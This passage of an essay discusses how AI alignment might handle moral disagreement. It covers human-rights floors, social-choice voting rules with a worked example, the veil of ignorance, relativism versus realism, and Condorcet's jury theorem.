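Developers could collect judgements from many populations but not let any majority override basic rights. Gabriel (2020) makes a strong case for this in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Rights are claims that individuals hold against the group, so they protect people who would be outvoted if the dataset mirrored the world's population. People can also support rights for different reasons. Some think human life is sacred, some see rights as part of a contract between state and citizen, and others value rights because they reduce suffering. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

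Requiring a model to respect a minimum set of rights would leave much of the hard case open. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee found that a Tasmanian law against gay sex violated the right to privacy. A model bound by that ruling could not endorse such a law, but it could still call homosexuality wrong, since people often think an act is wrong without wanting the state to punish it. Rights offer even less guidance on whether someone may skip a sister's wedding.

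Gabriel describes a related trade-off. Duties not to harm people have wide support but give little guidance, and rights to goods such as health care give more guidance with less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat people, so it is unclear what they require of a chatbot.

Rights can conflict, too, as when a quarantine protects health by restricting movement. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right, and scored their answers from 1 (strongly reject the limit) to 5 (strongly endorse it). The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil ones. Scores also varied by language. For the same scenarios, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

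Better training might reduce such inconsistency, but somebody would still have to decide which answer is correct. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine how to apply them to a particular case. Whoever interprets the floor therefore adds their own moral judgements.

### Several answers or several datasets

A model can sometimes avoid choosing between views by presenting several. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) suggests using voting rules to pick a small set of answers that represent what people think. The model could then list those answers. Someone deciding whether to move a parent into a care home might learn more from three common answers than from one.

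Presenting a range of views works less well for the 17-year-old. A list of every common view will include the view that being gay is wrong, and if the list is limited to reasonable views, someone has to decide which those are. An automated moderator can't present a range because it has to either remove a post or leave it up.

Communities could instead make and govern their own datasets. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, does something like this with recordings of Māori speech, which it licenses on terms meant to benefit Māori. This proposal comes closest to representation by authority, because a community could authorise the data and later withdraw it.

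Conitzer and colleagues compare building separate AI systems to friends splitting up for dinner when they can't agree on a restaurant. Each country could build its own system, or developers could collect everyone's judgements first and then group people who think alike.

Gabriel objects that local majorities can support oppressive practices. Splitting the data by country would leave a gay Nigerian worse off than a worldwide vote would, since the majority against them is larger in Nigeria. Grouping people by outlook would give that person more choice, but Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily and conflict with one another.

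### How the voting rule can decide the answer

If people have to share one system, social choice theory offers many ways to combine their individual views into a group decision. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options. Suppose the question is what to advise someone whose father can no longer live alone, and the options are to take him in (A), to share his care among the siblings (B) or to find a care home (C).

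| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known rules produce three different winners:

- The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, which is C, and transfers its votes. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
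- Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The results form a circle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, A's win over B, and B comes first.

Developers already use a voting rule in effect. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under idealised conditions, the standard way of training a reward model ranks answers as the Borda count does. The Borda count favours answers that few people dislike over ones that divide people. In the example, the care home has the fewest first choices but wins because only four voters put it last.

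The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose the list includes a second, slightly worse wording of B, and every voter ranks it just below the original. With four options, a first choice is worth three points, a second two and a third one. B now wins with 47 points, against 35 for C and 32 for A, although no voter has changed their mind about the father. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so how developers sample answers for rating can affect which moral view wins.

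Baum doubts that developers can avoid imposing their own ethics by aggregating people's views. Before any vote, someone has to decide who counts, how to find out what they think and how to combine the results. For example, an environmentalist who drives fast expresses one view in a questionnaire and another through their driving. Conitzer and colleagues agree that such choices are unavoidable and want developers to make them deliberately. That would be an improvement, since people can dispute a published rule more easily than one hidden in a training method.

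### Principles that people could accept as fair

Gabriel argues that developers should look for principles that people with different values could all accept as fair, instead of trying to identify the true moral theory. Even someone who found the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone, and building it into powerful AI would impose it on those who disagreed.

Gabriel considers democratic endorsement and Rawls's "veil of ignorance", as well as existing agreement on human rights. Behind the veil, people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be gay, devout or both would have good reason to reject a system that treats either group with contempt.

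In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) objects that people can also disagree about what anyone would choose behind the veil of ignorance and why a hypothetical choice should bind them. The veil may then become one more disputed moral theory.

Existing agreement can also be superficial. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines that found broad support for principles such as fairness and transparency but large differences in how these were interpreted. Few of the guidelines came from Africa or from South and Central America.

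Gabriel argues that no amount of data about people's judgements can settle what AI ought to do, because people can be mistaken, as they have been about serious injustices in the past. Moral datasets would therefore have much less authority under Gabriel's approach, but they could still show where a proposed principle conflicts with people's judgements of particular cases. A wide range of contributors would make that check more useful.

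### What relativism and realism imply

Whether data about people's judgements can show what is right depends partly on what moral truth is. According to cultural relativism, an act is right or wrong only by the standards of some culture. On this view, "Skipping the wedding is wrong" is incomplete without saying whose standards apply. Once we know whose morality a dataset represents, there may be no further question of whether that morality is correct.

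A relativist has little reason to want a dataset that mirrors the world's population, because it would mix the standards of different cultures. Separate, clearly labeled datasets for each culture would be more useful to them.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, so for them a survey is at most evidence of which claims are true. Robinson gives examples of two kinds of disagreement. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, they need a fair compromise, because there is no fact to discover. A realist who treats a moral survey as evidence treats it like the disagreement about the cinema.

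How much evidence a survey provides depends on how reliable its judges are. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Kevin Baum, 2025) discusses the classic result on this, Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and makes mistakes independently of the others. A majority of three judges is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If each judge has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

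The theorem fails if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, as annotators with a common prejudice do. This gives realists a reason to include judges from Lagos and Jakarta, whose mistakes may differ from those of Americans, but not a reason to include people in proportion to population.

People worldwide can agree on a value because of a common cause other than its truth. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that question the reliability of people's values because of how those values evolved. If evolution disposed people everywhere to favour relatives, finding the same preference in 60 societies would be weak evidence that it is right.

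Neither theory settles who may decide for others. A relativist still has to say who speaks for a culture whose members disagree. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that if people were certain of the moral truth, that truth could justify the rules built into AI. Because people lack that certainty, supporters of democratic methods seek a political justification instead by giving those affected a say.

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that crowdsourced judgements, human ratings and written constitutions don't provide enough evidence or political legitimacy for a model's answers to contested questions. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are ways of putting values into a model, and that developers could first choose the values democratically. They could, but nobody chose the values in Social Chemistry or ETHICS that way, so the criticism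 still applies to those datasets.

This lack of legitimacy matters more when people cannot avoid the system. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's advice about a wedding can ask another, or a friend. If a single company's model decided everyone's visa applications, its values would be much harder to avoid. Steingrüber and Baum therefore favour combining expert judgement and public participation with safeguards against monopoly.
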